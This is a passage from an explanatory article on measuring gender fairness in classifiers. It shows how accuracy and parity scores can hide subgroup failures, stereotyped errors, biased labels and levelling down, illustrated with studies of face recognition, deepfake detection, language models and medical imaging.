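Many fairness measures are near-duplicates. *Fair Enough: Searching for Sufficient Measures of Fairness* (2021), a different paper from the one by Han and colleagues, compared 26 measures on seven datasets. The measures fell into seven clusters, and in six clusters the typical level of agreement between measures was 100%. Swapping one measure for another in the same cluster would therefore seldom change a verdict.

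Less similar measures often disagree in the audio deepfake study by Fursule and colleagues, which tested five detectors on a public collection of real and artificial speech. Four detectors used the same type of neural network with different ways of representing sound (CQT, LogSpec, Wav2vec and WavLM), and the fifth, AASIST, worked on raw audio. The table gives the gaps between women and men in percentage points, calculated from the published rates.

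| Detector | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 2.0 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| CQT | 9.0 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| LogSpec | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Wav2vec | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| WavLM | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

LogSpec is the most even on the first three measures. AASIST is the most even on precision but has the second-largest gap in false positives. Among the five detectors, which of two is fairer depends on the measure in six of the ten pairs. In the other four, the same detector is fairer on all four measures.

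The fifth measure in the study, treatment equality, compares women and men by the number of false positives per false negative. For CQT, the figures were 2.79 for women and 1.57 for men. The gap is 1.22, so one minus the gap is negative and can't serve as a parity term. The ratio form still gives a usable value, 0.56.

The sizes of these gaps are more reliable than their directions. The study defines fake speech as the positive class, but for the four detectors other than AASIST, the published figures are consistent with one another only if genuine speech is the positive class. If so, a voice login built on CQT, the detector in the earlier example, would wrongly reject men more often, not women.

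Under the same reading, WavLM is a real example of the first hiring case. The team's follow-up paper, *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila, 2026), gives the ratio of genuine to fake recordings for each gender. With those ratios, WavLM's accuracy is about 82% for both women and men. Accuracy parity is therefore almost perfect and the product is 0.82, although precision differs by 4.4 points between the genders.

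The follow-up also describes a fix in which Fursule and colleagues gave AASIST separate cut-offs for women and men. The false positive gap shrank from 7.8 to 3.6 points, but the reported equal opportunity gap grew from 0.7 to 3.5. A score based on the false positive gap would therefore improve, while one based on the equal opportunity gap would get worse. On a second detector, the same fix narrowed both gaps.

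Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tried to measure disagreement between fairness metrics directly, but the evidence is weak. The study tested two face-recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, on whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names (A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z). The results therefore can't be used to compare genders.

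The study's Fairness Disagreement Index compares the four groups' scores and rankings on accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates. An index of 0 means complete agreement. FaceNet's index was between 1.10 and 1.14 at five cut-offs, and ArcFace's was between 0.99 and 1.05. Alsayed takes these values as substantial disagreement.

The group results in the paper suggest otherwise, since all three measures put the groups in the same order. From the first group to the last, accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.83, the false positive rate rises from 0.05 to 0.10, and the false negative rate rises from 0.03 to 0.06. Entering these figures in the formula gives an index of about 0.91, but almost all of that comes from mixing accuracy, where higher is better, with error rates, where higher is worse. With accuracy converted to an error rate, the index is 0.02. The published values may have the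 same flaw. The first group's results are also inconsistent, since false positive and false negative rates of 5% and 3% imply an accuracy of at least 95%, not 90%.

### Differences, ratios and the four-fifths rule

Even after an evaluator chooses which rate to compare, the conclusion can depend on whether parity is measured as a difference or a ratio, especially when rates are low. Selection rates of 2% and 1% give a parity term of 0.99 in the difference form and 0.50 in the ratio form. If h is the higher rate, the ratio form subtracts 1/h times as much from 1 as the difference form does, which is 50 times as much when h is 2%.

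Face recognition often works at much lower rates. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) describes the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, a parity score from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland:

FDR = 1 − (α × A + (1 − α) × B)

A is the largest difference between groups in false matches, where the system mistakes two people for the same person. B is the largest difference in false non-matches, where it treats one person as two different people. The evaluator sets the weight α between 0 and 1. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 for men and 1 in 1,000 for women, with no other gap. Women are falsely matched ten times as often, but with α at one half the score is still 0.9996. If a false match can lead to an arrest, the ratio form gives a better warning of the disparity.

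The four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines also uses a ratio. A group falls below the rule's 80% line when its selection rate is more than 12 percentage points below a highest rate of 60%, or more than 0.4 points below a highest rate of 2%.

Small numbers make such ratios unreliable. If an employer hires two of 100 men and one of 100 women, the ratio is 0.50, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. The guidelines, as set out by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), make exceptions that a parity term does not. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A smaller one may still count if it is significant both statistically and practically, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying.

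The one-sided program in the first hiring case has a selection ratio of 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, which is below the line, as is the ratio for the perfect classifier in the second case. But the guidelines let an employer justify a test with adverse impact by showing that it predicts job performance. If two tests are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. Accuracy therefore comes first, and parity decides between tests of similar accuracy, whereas a product lets parity make up for a large loss of accuracy.

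The rule may not last. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring.

### Which error matters in which use?

In hiring, the main harm is usually the rejection of qualified people. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI screening can reject them for reasons even the employer can't explain. Burrows says the legal question about any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires. That is a reason to use equal opportunity, which would have caught the one-sided program.

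It needs trustworthy labels, though, and employers rarely learn how well rejected applicants would have done. Comparing selection rates requires no labels, so it is a useful second check. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions. In her view, it is hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

Demographic parity is a poor choice for diagnosis too, because many diseases are more common in one gender. Equal rates of breast cancer diagnosis would mean missing the disease in women or diagnosing it in men who don't have it. When missed cases are the main danger, the score should compare true positive rates. When a positive result leads directly to risky treatment, equalized odds is a better choice because it also compares false positive rates. If a doctor sees a probability instead of a yes or no, calibration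 matters most. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a probability that means different things for different groups gives the person using it a reason to treat those groups differently.

A content moderation filter can harm women by leaving up abuse aimed at them or by removing harmless posts they wrote. If "abusive" is the positive class, the first error is a false negative and the second is a false positive. Measuring parity for the first means grouping posts by the target's gender, and for the second by the author's, so one parity term can't cover both.

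Some moderation systems first work out which group a post is about. Gupta and colleagues argue that mistaking a post about one group for a post about another is as bad as the reverse, so they prefer accuracy parity for this step. They accept, though, that missed abuse is the larger concern for the people it targets.

They compared training methods on 44,816 posts about seven racial and ethnic groups. Ordinary training left a gap of 21.9 points in balanced accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups. A method designed to equalize missed posts cut the gap to 11.4 points, and their own method, designed to equalize accuracy, cut it to 5.5. The first method found more of the posts about each group, with an average true positive rate of 71% against 68%. But its average precision was 54%, against 79%, so it wrongly attributed far more posts to groups.

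## What can a high score hide?

A parity term measures only the gap between women and men, whichever rate it compares. Several problems do not show up in that gap, and some do not show up in accuracy either.

### Which gender is worse off

An absolute gap has no sign, so the score can't show which gender is worse off, and it isn't always women.

In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) gave language models openings such as "My friend is a doctor" and recorded the pronouns in the continuations. Half of the 80 occupations were male-dominated and half female-dominated. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" 72% of the time and "he" 26%. Shan and colleagues suggest that such results come from overcorrecting an older bias towards men. A model biased towards men could have the same 46-point gap, and a developer who mistook one bias for the other would correct in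 the wrong direction and make the imbalance worse.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports a related case in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On Winogender sentences, GPT-J-6B, an older model, had the lowest gender calibration error of the models compared, yet its error was substantially higher for female pronouns.

Reporting a signed gap, such as the women's rate minus the men's, reveals the direction at no extra cost.

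### Mistakes that follow stereotypes

Two models with the same accuracy and parity can make different kinds of mistakes. One may fail on difficult sentences of every sort, while the other fails mainly where a stereotype suggests the wrong answer.

In 2022 Tal and colleagues looked for this difference in three families of language models, each available in several sizes. In their first test, which had no right answer, models filled the blank in sentences of the form "___ worked as a/an [occupation]". The researchers measured how strongly each model favoured the pronoun that matched the occupation's majority gender in US employment statistics. In both families tested this way, RoBERTa and T5, the larger models had a stronger average preference.

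Winogender seemed to show the opposite. Within each family, larger models had higher accuracy and higher gender parity scores, so their product would have risen with size. To explain the conflict, Tal and colleagues sorted the errors, counting each pair that lowered the parity score as a gender error. The error followed a stereotype if the model failed on the sentence that went against the occupation's usual gender, for example by correctly linking "he" but not "she" to an engineer. Each cell below gives the percentage of all errors that followed a stereotype, then the percentage that went against one.

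| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 17 / 3 | 29 / 3 | 41 / 0 |
| RoBERTa | 11 / 6 | (only two sizes) | 21 / 1 |
| T5 | 9 / 7 | 15 / 5 | 16 / 1 |

In every family, a larger share of the bigger models' errors followed stereotypes. The share of all errors that depended on gender also increased with size in DeBERTa and RoBERTa, but in T5 it rose from 16% to 20% and then fell to 17%.

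Tal and colleagues conclude that larger models behave in a more biased way. That is true of the share of errors that are stereotypical, but this share can rise while the number of stereotypical errors falls. If a small model made 100 errors, 17 of them stereotypical, and a large one made 30 errors, 12 of them stereotypical, users of the large model would meet fewer stereotypes. Its errors would still be more one-sided than the score suggested.

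Later tests had mixed results. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) used WinoBias, a test in which each sentence mentions two occupations, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. The correct answer fits the stereotype in half of the sentences and contradicts it in the other half. There are only two possible answers, so every error in the second half follows the stereotype. The last column below comes from the published accuracies.

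| Model | Errors when the answer fits the stereotype | Errors when it contradicts the stereotype | Share of all errors that follow the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 29.3% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.7% | 16.1% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.3% | 10.0% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0% | 40.2% | 79% |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 5.3% | 21.3% | 80% |

Larger Qwen models made far fewer stereotypical and anti-stereotypical errors, but the stereotypical share of their errors stayed at about three quarters. Tal and colleagues, by contrast, found that this share rose with model size.

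Comparing accuracy for "he" and "she" could miss a model's reliance on stereotypes. Suppose each pronoun appears equally often in sentences that match the stereotype and sentences that contradict it. A model that always followed the stereotype would then be right half the time for each pronoun, with no accuracy gap.

Marcuzzi and colleagues also inserted mistakes typical of people learning English, such as wrong prepositions. At the highest level of mistakes, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 96.7% to 90.9% where the answer fitted the stereotype and from 90.0% to 78.7% where it didn't, so the gap almost doubled, from 6.7 to 12.2 points. A good result on well-written English can therefore hide stereotyping that non-native writers would encounter.

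*BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of social bias, including gender. When a question doesn't give enough information, the right answer is "unknown". Models got only 0.16% to 2.28% of these questions wrong, but 48% to 83% of the wrong answers matched a stereotype. One of the two wrong options is stereotypical, so random errors would match about half the time, and only the upper part of that range is clear evidence of bias. When the text did contain the answer, models got 7% to 29% wrong, but at most 4.4% of the errors were stereotypical. Most were overly cautious "unknown" answers.

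Adding a warning about bias to the prompt cut Qwen3-14B's error rate on the unanswerable questions from 1.30% to 0.16% but raised it on the answerable ones from 11% to 29%.

The effect of model size also depends on the test. In *GG-BBQ* (2025), a German version of the gender questions, the largest models were the most accurate and had lower bias scores when the text contained the answer. When it didn't, their bias scores were mostly close to the maximum. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models in 30 European languages and found stronger gender stereotypes in larger models. It measured associations rather than mistakes, by checking whether a model gave a higher probability to the masculine or the feminine version of a sentence.

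Sorting errors by whether they follow a stereotype reveals the problem, provided the test identifies the stereotypical answer. Winogender and WinoBias make this possible, but most ordinary datasets lack this information.

### Subgroups of women and men

An average for women can hide a group of women for whom a classifier works badly. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classified faces as female or male, as they stood in the spring of 2017. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type.

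| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

These rates behave as the share of each group's faces that the program got wrong, although the paper describes them as one minus precision. For example, Microsoft's four subgroup rates, weighted by group size, average 6.3%, the same as its overall error rate.

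Microsoft's program would have a product score of 0.937 × 0.919, or 0.86. The parity term reflects the gap between women and men, but it doesn't show that most of the failures were on darker-skinned women. Lighter-skinned women had a lower error rate than darker-skinned men. Differences in photograph quality between countries could have affected the results, so Buolamwini and Gebru also examined the South African photographs separately, since their quality was consistent. In that set, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and made no errors on the other groups.

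In that study the score at least fell. It need not fall at all, as an invented test of 100 women and 100 men shows:

| Correct predictions | Majority group | Minority group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 76 of 80 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 84 of 100 |
| Men | 68 of 80 (85%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 84 of 100 |

The classifier is 84% accurate for both women and men, so parity is 1 and the product score is 0.84, even though the classifier is less than 50% accurate for minority women. If half of each gender are actual positives and each gender's errors are split evenly between false positives and false negatives, women and men also have the same selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and precision.

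Real results can come close to this. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) audited five widely used face image datasets and found that all underrepresented some combinations of age, race and gender. They then trained identical classifiers on the two most balanced datasets, UTKFace and FairFace, and on a more balanced one of their own, BalancedFace. The table shows the accuracy of two of these three classifiers, and the last row averages the five groups with equal weight.

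| Group | UTKFace, women | UTKFace, men | BalancedFace, women | BalancedFace, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 83.0% | 80.1% | 78.5% | 76.0% |
| Black | 55.0% | 92.5% | 72.1% | 73.5% |
| East Asian | 88.2% | 70.1% | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| Indian | 76.0% | 89.0% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 86.5% | 65.0% | 79.0% | 71.5% |
| Average | 77.7% | 79.3% | 77.6% | 74.6% |

With UTKFace, the average gap within the five groups is 18.6 points, but the gap between the averages for women and men is only 1.6 points, because the gaps favor women in some groups and men in others. The Southeast Asian figures need caution, since the audit lists that group as missing from both older collections. Without them, the gap between the averages for women and men is 7.4 points, less than half the average gap within the remaining groups (17.9).

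Accuracy was lower for men than for women in three of the five racial groups, although Bahiru and colleagues summarise the two older collections as producing more errors on women's faces. The gender with the lower accuracy also changed with age. The UTKFace classifier correctly classified 85% of girls and 65% of boys aged 3 to 9, but 68% of women and 93.5% of men in their sixties.

Reporting accuracy for each combination of gender, race and age would reveal these failures if the data include those characteristics. But the number of combinations grows quickly (BalancedFace has 189), and figures for very small subgroups are noisy.

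### Gaps that cancel between classes

The same cancellation can happen between the classes a classifier predicts. For example, a program that sorts recordings into joy and anger might be tested on equal numbers of joy and anger recordings from each gender. If it recognises 80% of women's joy and 60% of their anger, but 60% of men's joy and 80% of their anger, its accuracy is 70% for both genders. The parity term is then 1, despite a 20-point gap between the genders for each emotion.

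*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a likely real example. The researchers tested speech-processing models on recordings in English, Japanese and German, each labelled with one of seven emotions. Given German speech with a transcript, one model, Voxtral-Mini-3B, was 53.3% accurate for both women and men. The published accuracy gap is 0.00, which fits 280 correct answers out of 525 for women and 296 out of 555 for men. But the gap between women's and men's true positive rates averaged 7.14 points across the seven emotions.

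A group's accuracy is the average of its true positive rates, weighted by how common each emotion is in that group. If women and men expressed each emotion equally often, equal accuracy would require some gaps in these rates to favour women and others to favour men, so that they cancel out. If the mix of emotions differed, that could account for part of the tie. The benchmark doesn't give the direction of the gap for each emotion, so the cancellation is an inference. Some of the 7.14 points may also be noise from rare emotions.

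The benchmark's own summary figure makes the disparity look even smaller. It averages the gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate, F1 and accuracy, which gives 2.39 points for this model.

The remedy is to report each class separately, with signed gaps. An average of absolute gaps shows that something is wrong, but not which emotions the model misses for which gender. Similarly, Pang and colleagues' training method penalises the largest gap in any one language, so that small gaps in other languages can't offset it.

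### People outside the two categories

A female/male parity term leaves out anyone who is neither a woman nor a man. Suppose 2% of the people in a test are non-binary and a classifier is wrong about all of them. These errors lower overall accuracy by at most two percentage points and don't change parity. If the dataset excludes these people, accuracy doesn't fall either.

Datasets often have no category for people who are neither female nor male. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled people as female or male from names, titles and appearance because the commercial programs they tested used only those two categories, and they criticised this view of gender as reductionist. Bahiru and colleagues planned to include a third category, "other", but couldn't find enough images for it.

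The Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index compares eleven sets of pronouns: "he", "she", "they" and eight newer ones, such as "xe" and "ze". It averages seven measures, each from 0 to 1:

- whether a model keeps using the pronouns it has been given
- whether changing the pronoun changes the sentiment of the text
- whether it changes how toxic the text is
- whether it changes the meaning substantially
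- which pronouns the model associates with traits and hobbies
- which pronouns it associates with occupations
- whether it solves mathematics problems equally well whichever pronoun they contain

For occupations, the score is one minus the sum of squared differences between the model's use of each pronoun and an equal share, averaged over the prompts. The calculation excludes "they" because most models use it so often, which leaves ten sets of pronouns. A model that always wrote "she" would score 0.10. One that split its answers equally between "he" and "she" would have perfect female/male parity but score only 0.60. The formula penalizes missing pronouns, but equal use of all ten is a debatable ideal when most people use "he" or "she".

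Shan and colleagues tested 22 models, and none produced any of the newer pronouns unless the prompt contained them. When it did, Claude 4 continued with the right ones 75% of the time on average, compared with 22% for the much older GPT-2.

The index's measures for keeping pronouns and for mathematics both use the formula 1/(1 + σ/μ), where μ is the average accuracy over the pronouns and σ is the standard deviation. A model that was right 10% of the time with every pronoun would score a perfect 1, just as a coin flip has perfect accuracy parity. The index also averages its seven measures, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. Claude 4, for example, did well at keeping pronouns but poorly on stereotypes.

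More detailed reporting helps only if the data include people or pronouns outside the two categories, because nobody can recover a third group from a dataset with only two labels.

### Biases other than gender

A gender parity term doesn't measure bias by race, religion or any other characteristic, so a developer could improve it while making another bias worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested this with the idealized CAT score, which multiplies a language model's ability to recognise meaningful text by its balance between stereotypes and anti-stereotypes. The researchers applied four bias-reduction methods to ten models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each method targeted gender, race, religion and profession in turn, making 160 experiments, and the researchers measured all four kinds of bias each time.

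The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. Scores for the other three biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of the comparisons. When the target was race, the average score for race fell by 1.7 points and the average for profession by 3.2.

Chand and colleagues suggest that models don't store gender, race and religion as separate concepts, so changing one disturbs the others. More than two thirds of the comparisons with untargeted biases showed no significant deterioration, so the results don't establish their hypothesis that such harm is inevitable. The test had only 242 items on gender and 78 on religion, so changes in those scores are less reliable than changes for race or profession.

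Measuring the other biases before and after any change would reveal its side effects. Reporting accuracy and gender parity separately would also show whether a model had become more stereotyped or just less accurate.

### Labels that are already biased

If the labels are less accurate for one gender, a classifier can match them equally often for women and men and still treat the two unequally.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men visit a clinic, and 50 of each are in pain. Doctors record pain for all 50 of those men but only 30 of those women. One classifier reproduces the records exactly, and another detects everyone who is really in pain.

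| | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Product score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records, judged by the records | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Detects real pain, judged by the records | 80% | 100% | 0.72 |
| Copies the records, judged by real pain | 80% | 100% | 0.72 |
| Detects real pain, judged by real pain | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The classifier that misses 40% of women's pain gets a perfect score when judged by the records. The one that makes no mistakes gets 0.72, because 20 of its correct findings for women count as false positives. Comparing true positive rates wouldn't help, since both classifiers find all the pain the doctors recorded.

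Demographic parity would favour the better classifier here, by 0.90 to 0.80, but only because equal numbers of women and men are in pain. An evaluator with only the records can't tell whether the doctors overlooked women's pain or more men than women were in pain.

Settling the question requires better evidence for at least a sample of cases, such as the patients' own reports, a second examination or later diagnoses, because no breakdown of the same labels will settle it. Smirnov and colleagues had such evidence for their texts because they knew the emotion behind each one.

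### Different decisions from equal models

Two classifiers can have identical accuracy and parity but be wrong about different people. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* by training the same kind of model repeatedly on the same data. They changed only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training.

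In one test, the models predicted students' performance. Before any correction for unfairness, they mostly agreed about each student. After a correction that reduced the gaps in error rates between groups, the models were still alike in accuracy and fairness, but they agreed about only roughly half of the students. For 20% of students, the prediction was comparable to a coin flip, since it depended on the random seed rather than on anything about the student.

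Long and colleagues also proved that accuracy and accuracy parity can't rule out extreme disagreement between models unless the models are perfect. Suppose ten classifiers are each wrong about a different tenth of the women and a different tenth of the men. All ten are 90% accurate for both genders and have a product score of 0.90, yet every person gets a wrong answer from exactly one of them. Long and colleagues constructed such models for the proof, so it shows that this much disagreement is possible, not that it is normal.

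A fairness requirement can increase disagreement between classifiers, even though it rules some of them out. Long and colleagues explain this with classifiers that accept everyone above a cut-off. In their example, a single cut-off gives the highest accuracy, but its average gap in error rates is 0.15. A limit of 0.10 rules it out and leaves two equally accurate cut-offs, one on each side of it. People who fall between these two are accepted by one classifier and rejected by the other, and neither accuracy nor fairness gives a reason to prefer one.

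The size of the effect depends on the method. On data from Brazil's college entrance exam, with students grouped by race, corrections cut the average gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%. Two methods made predictions more stable for half of the students but much less stable for the rest. Models corrected by another method agreed on their predictions for 90% of students.

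To find out whether different versions of a model give the same person conflicting predictions, developers have to train several versions and count the people affected, which is expensive for large models. Breaking down one model's results by gender, subgroup or type of error can't reveal these conflicts. Long and colleagues found that averaging the scores of several models makes the decisions more stable. On the Brazilian data, averages of 30 corrected models were about as consistent as single models before the correction, and the gaps in error rates remained small.

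## Do accuracy and parity conflict in practice?

Accuracy and parity conflict in most experiments. Increasing a classifier's parity has lowered its accuracy by anywhere from less than half a percentage point to more than 13 points, depending on the method, the data and the measure of parity. The product score rises in some of these cases and falls in others. In at least one case, it rises even though one group lost accuracy and the other gained almost nothing.

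### Training for equal accuracy

In *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on two collections of posts: 89,517 online comments about women or men, and 24,783 tweets that a program had sorted by whether the writing looked like African American English or Standard American English.

The method adds a penalty during training that grows with the difference between the two groups' average errors. The study compared it with two older penalties, one meant to equalize miss rates and the other false positive rates. The table gives accuracy for each group. It also gives overall accuracy multiplied by one minus the accuracy gap, a score that was not part of the study.

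| Penalty | Comments about women | Comments about men | Product score | Standard English tweets | African American English tweets | Product score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.4% | 82.5% | 0.814 | 90.4% | 84.5% | 0.836 |
| Accuracy gap | 84.5% | 84.2% | 0.841 | 87.4% | 87.3% | 0.872 |
| Miss rates | 85.2% | 83.4% | 0.829 | 87.8% | 86.9% | 0.867 |
| False positive rates | 84.2% | 82.9% | 0.826 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 0.842 |

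The penalty on the accuracy gap nearly closed both gaps, but it lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 points on the comments and 1.5 points on the tweets. The 0.3-point drop combines a fall of 1.9 points for comments about women with a rise of 1.7 points for comments about men.

The last row shows levelling down on the tweets. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points for Standard English, and the 0.05-point rise for African American English was smaller than the variation between training runs. The product score still rose from 0.836 to 0.842. With the correction for chance, which replaces A with 2A − 1, it would have fallen from 0.731 to 0.708.

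Gupta and colleagues also traced the Pareto front by training a second network that generates a classifier for any chosen balance of accuracy and fairness. As they shifted the balance towards fairness, overall accuracy stayed fairly steady with the first two penalties. With the penalty on false positive rates, accuracy fell about as much as the gap did.

### Small losses in medical imaging

*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) tests a new training penalty on 3,300 retinal maps, about half of them from people with glaucoma. At each step, the method finds the group, by age, race or sex, whose diseased images get the lowest predicted probabilities and the group whose healthy images get the highest. The penalty pushes those images away from images of the opposite class.

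Their measure of disparity is one minus the average of two ratios, the smaller true positive rate divided by the larger and the smaller false positive rate divided by the larger. One minus the disparity can serve as a parity term. The second-to-last column shows this term multiplied by AUC, and the last column shows it multiplied by AUC rescaled so that guessing scores 0.

| Method | AUC | Disparity by sex | AUC × parity | Rescaled AUC × parity |
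|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.845 | 0.261 | 0.624 | 0.510 |
| New penalty | 0.839 | 0.161 | 0.704 | 0.569 |
| Adversarial training | 0.837 | 0.195 | 0.674 | 0.543 |
| JTT (more weight on misclassified images) | 0.784 | 0.171 | 0.650 | 0.471 |
| FaMI (removes demographic information) | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.648 | 0.470 |
| FairBatch (rebalances training batches) | 0.817 | 0.253 | 0.610 | 0.474 |
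| GDRO (more weight on the worst group) | 0.834 | 0.271 | 0.608 | 0.487 |

The new penalty cut the disparity by more than a third and lowered AUC by 0.006. JTT and FaMI cut the disparity almost as much but lowered AUC ten times as much. Both methods score higher than ordinary training on the plain product but lower on the rescaled one. On 82,282 chest X-rays, the new penalty cut the disparity by sex from 0.112 to 0.054 and lowered AUC by 0.007.

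Kurian and colleagues measured disparity at a particular cut-off, but AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off. The share of correct diagnoses at that cut-off could therefore have fallen by more than the AUC did.

### A large loss on census data

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) compares four methods with ordinary training on data from a large US census survey. The models predicted income, employment, public health coverage and whether people had moved house. The audit used 560 combinations of task, data split and random seed, and some runs hid part of the race and sex labels from the methods. The table shows average changes from ordinary training in percentage points, where a negative number means a smaller gap or lower accuracy.

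| Method | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap, women and men | Equalized-odds gap, race-by-sex groups | Accuracy of the worst race-by-sex group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the training data | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Mixing records across states and years | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Mixing records across race and sex groups | −1.0 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| Threshold optimizer | −13.3 | −1.7 | −8.7 | −13.3 |

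The threshold optimizer does not change the trained model. It sets a separate cut-off for each group so that true and false positive rates match across groups. It was the only method that changed the gaps much.

On the published averages, none of the four methods would beat ordinary training on accuracy times gender parity. The averages give only changes, without starting levels, but the changes for gender are enough to show this. One method lost 13.3 points of accuracy and narrowed the gender gap by 1.7 points, which would raise the score only if the gap had started at 89 points or more. The other three left the gap unchanged or slightly wider and gained almost no accuracy.

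For the race-by-sex groups, whether the threshold optimizer raises the score depends on how accuracy is measured. If ordinary training was 80% accurate, the optimizer would raise the score only if the original gap was above 56 points. But the optimizer, unlike the other methods, was built to maximize balanced accuracy, which fell by only 5.7 points. If balanced accuracy started at 70% and the gap at 30 points, the score calculated with balanced accuracy would rise from 0.490 to 0.506.

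The results for the income task alone are more troubling. The optimizer cut the race-by-sex gap by 13.6 points, but overall accuracy fell by 9.5 points and the lowest accuracy of any group fell by 13.2. If accuracy started at 80% and the gap at 30 points, the score would rise from 0.56 to 0.59 despite these losses.

Tomar concludes that the threshold optimizer works by levelling down. Each group's predictions allow only certain combinations of true and false positive rates. Equalized odds requires a combination that every group can reach, so the group with the least informative predictions limits the others. This explains losses in the better-served groups. Part of the worst group's loss comes instead from switching the goal to balanced accuracy, since the lowest balanced accuracy of any group fell by only 3.2 points.

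In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested Fairlearn's threshold optimizer in eight evaluations, in fields such as lending, health care and education. The optimizer narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it was originally above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it was below 5 points. Two evaluations used the same law-school data, and counting those once changes the 9 in 14 to 6 in 11 or 7 in 12. Each of the five failures among the large gaps became a success when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the cut-offs on data that the model had not trained on. The result for small gaps rests on only four cases, but it makes sense, because a correction to a nearly fair classifier has little to improve and can easily overshoot.

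### Who bears the cost?

Fairness methods don't always level down, that is, make some groups worse off without helping any. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, describe earlier studies of image and text classifiers in which the methods did level down, sometimes lowering results for every group. But when they tested eight methods on 44 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting income or creditworthiness, they found that gains for one group came with losses for another.

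The true positive rate of the disadvantaged group rose by a statistically large amount in 22% to 88% of tasks, depending on the method. The rate for the advantaged group fell by a large amount in 25% to 63% of tasks. If the advantaged group is men and the positive prediction is good credit, a fall in this rate means the program wrongly turned down more creditworthy men. The methods that improved fairness most also tended to produce the largest gains and losses.

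Chen and colleagues then applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group, leaving everyone else's predictions unchanged. The disadvantaged group kept its gains and the advantaged group lost nothing. Compared with applying the method to everyone, overall accuracy was about the same, and the share of people who received a favourable prediction was about one percentage point higher. A bank might accept approving more people, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs could not, because each extra offer to a woman would mean one fewer for a man.

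### When is a conflict unavoidable?

Demographic parity lowers accuracy when base rates differ and the classifier is already very accurate. In any group, the share of wrong predictions is at least the difference between the selection rate and the base rate. If 23% of women's frames show pain and a model marks only 15%, it misses pain in at least 8% of women's frames. Under parity, women and men have the same selection rate, so their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

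In the shoulder-pain data, that difference is 11.7 points. If the groups are equal in size, no classifier that satisfies demographic parity can be more than about 94.1% accurate. The support vector machine was 97.1% accurate, so it would have to lose about three points of accuracy to satisfy parity, but a model that was 85% accurate might not have to lose any.

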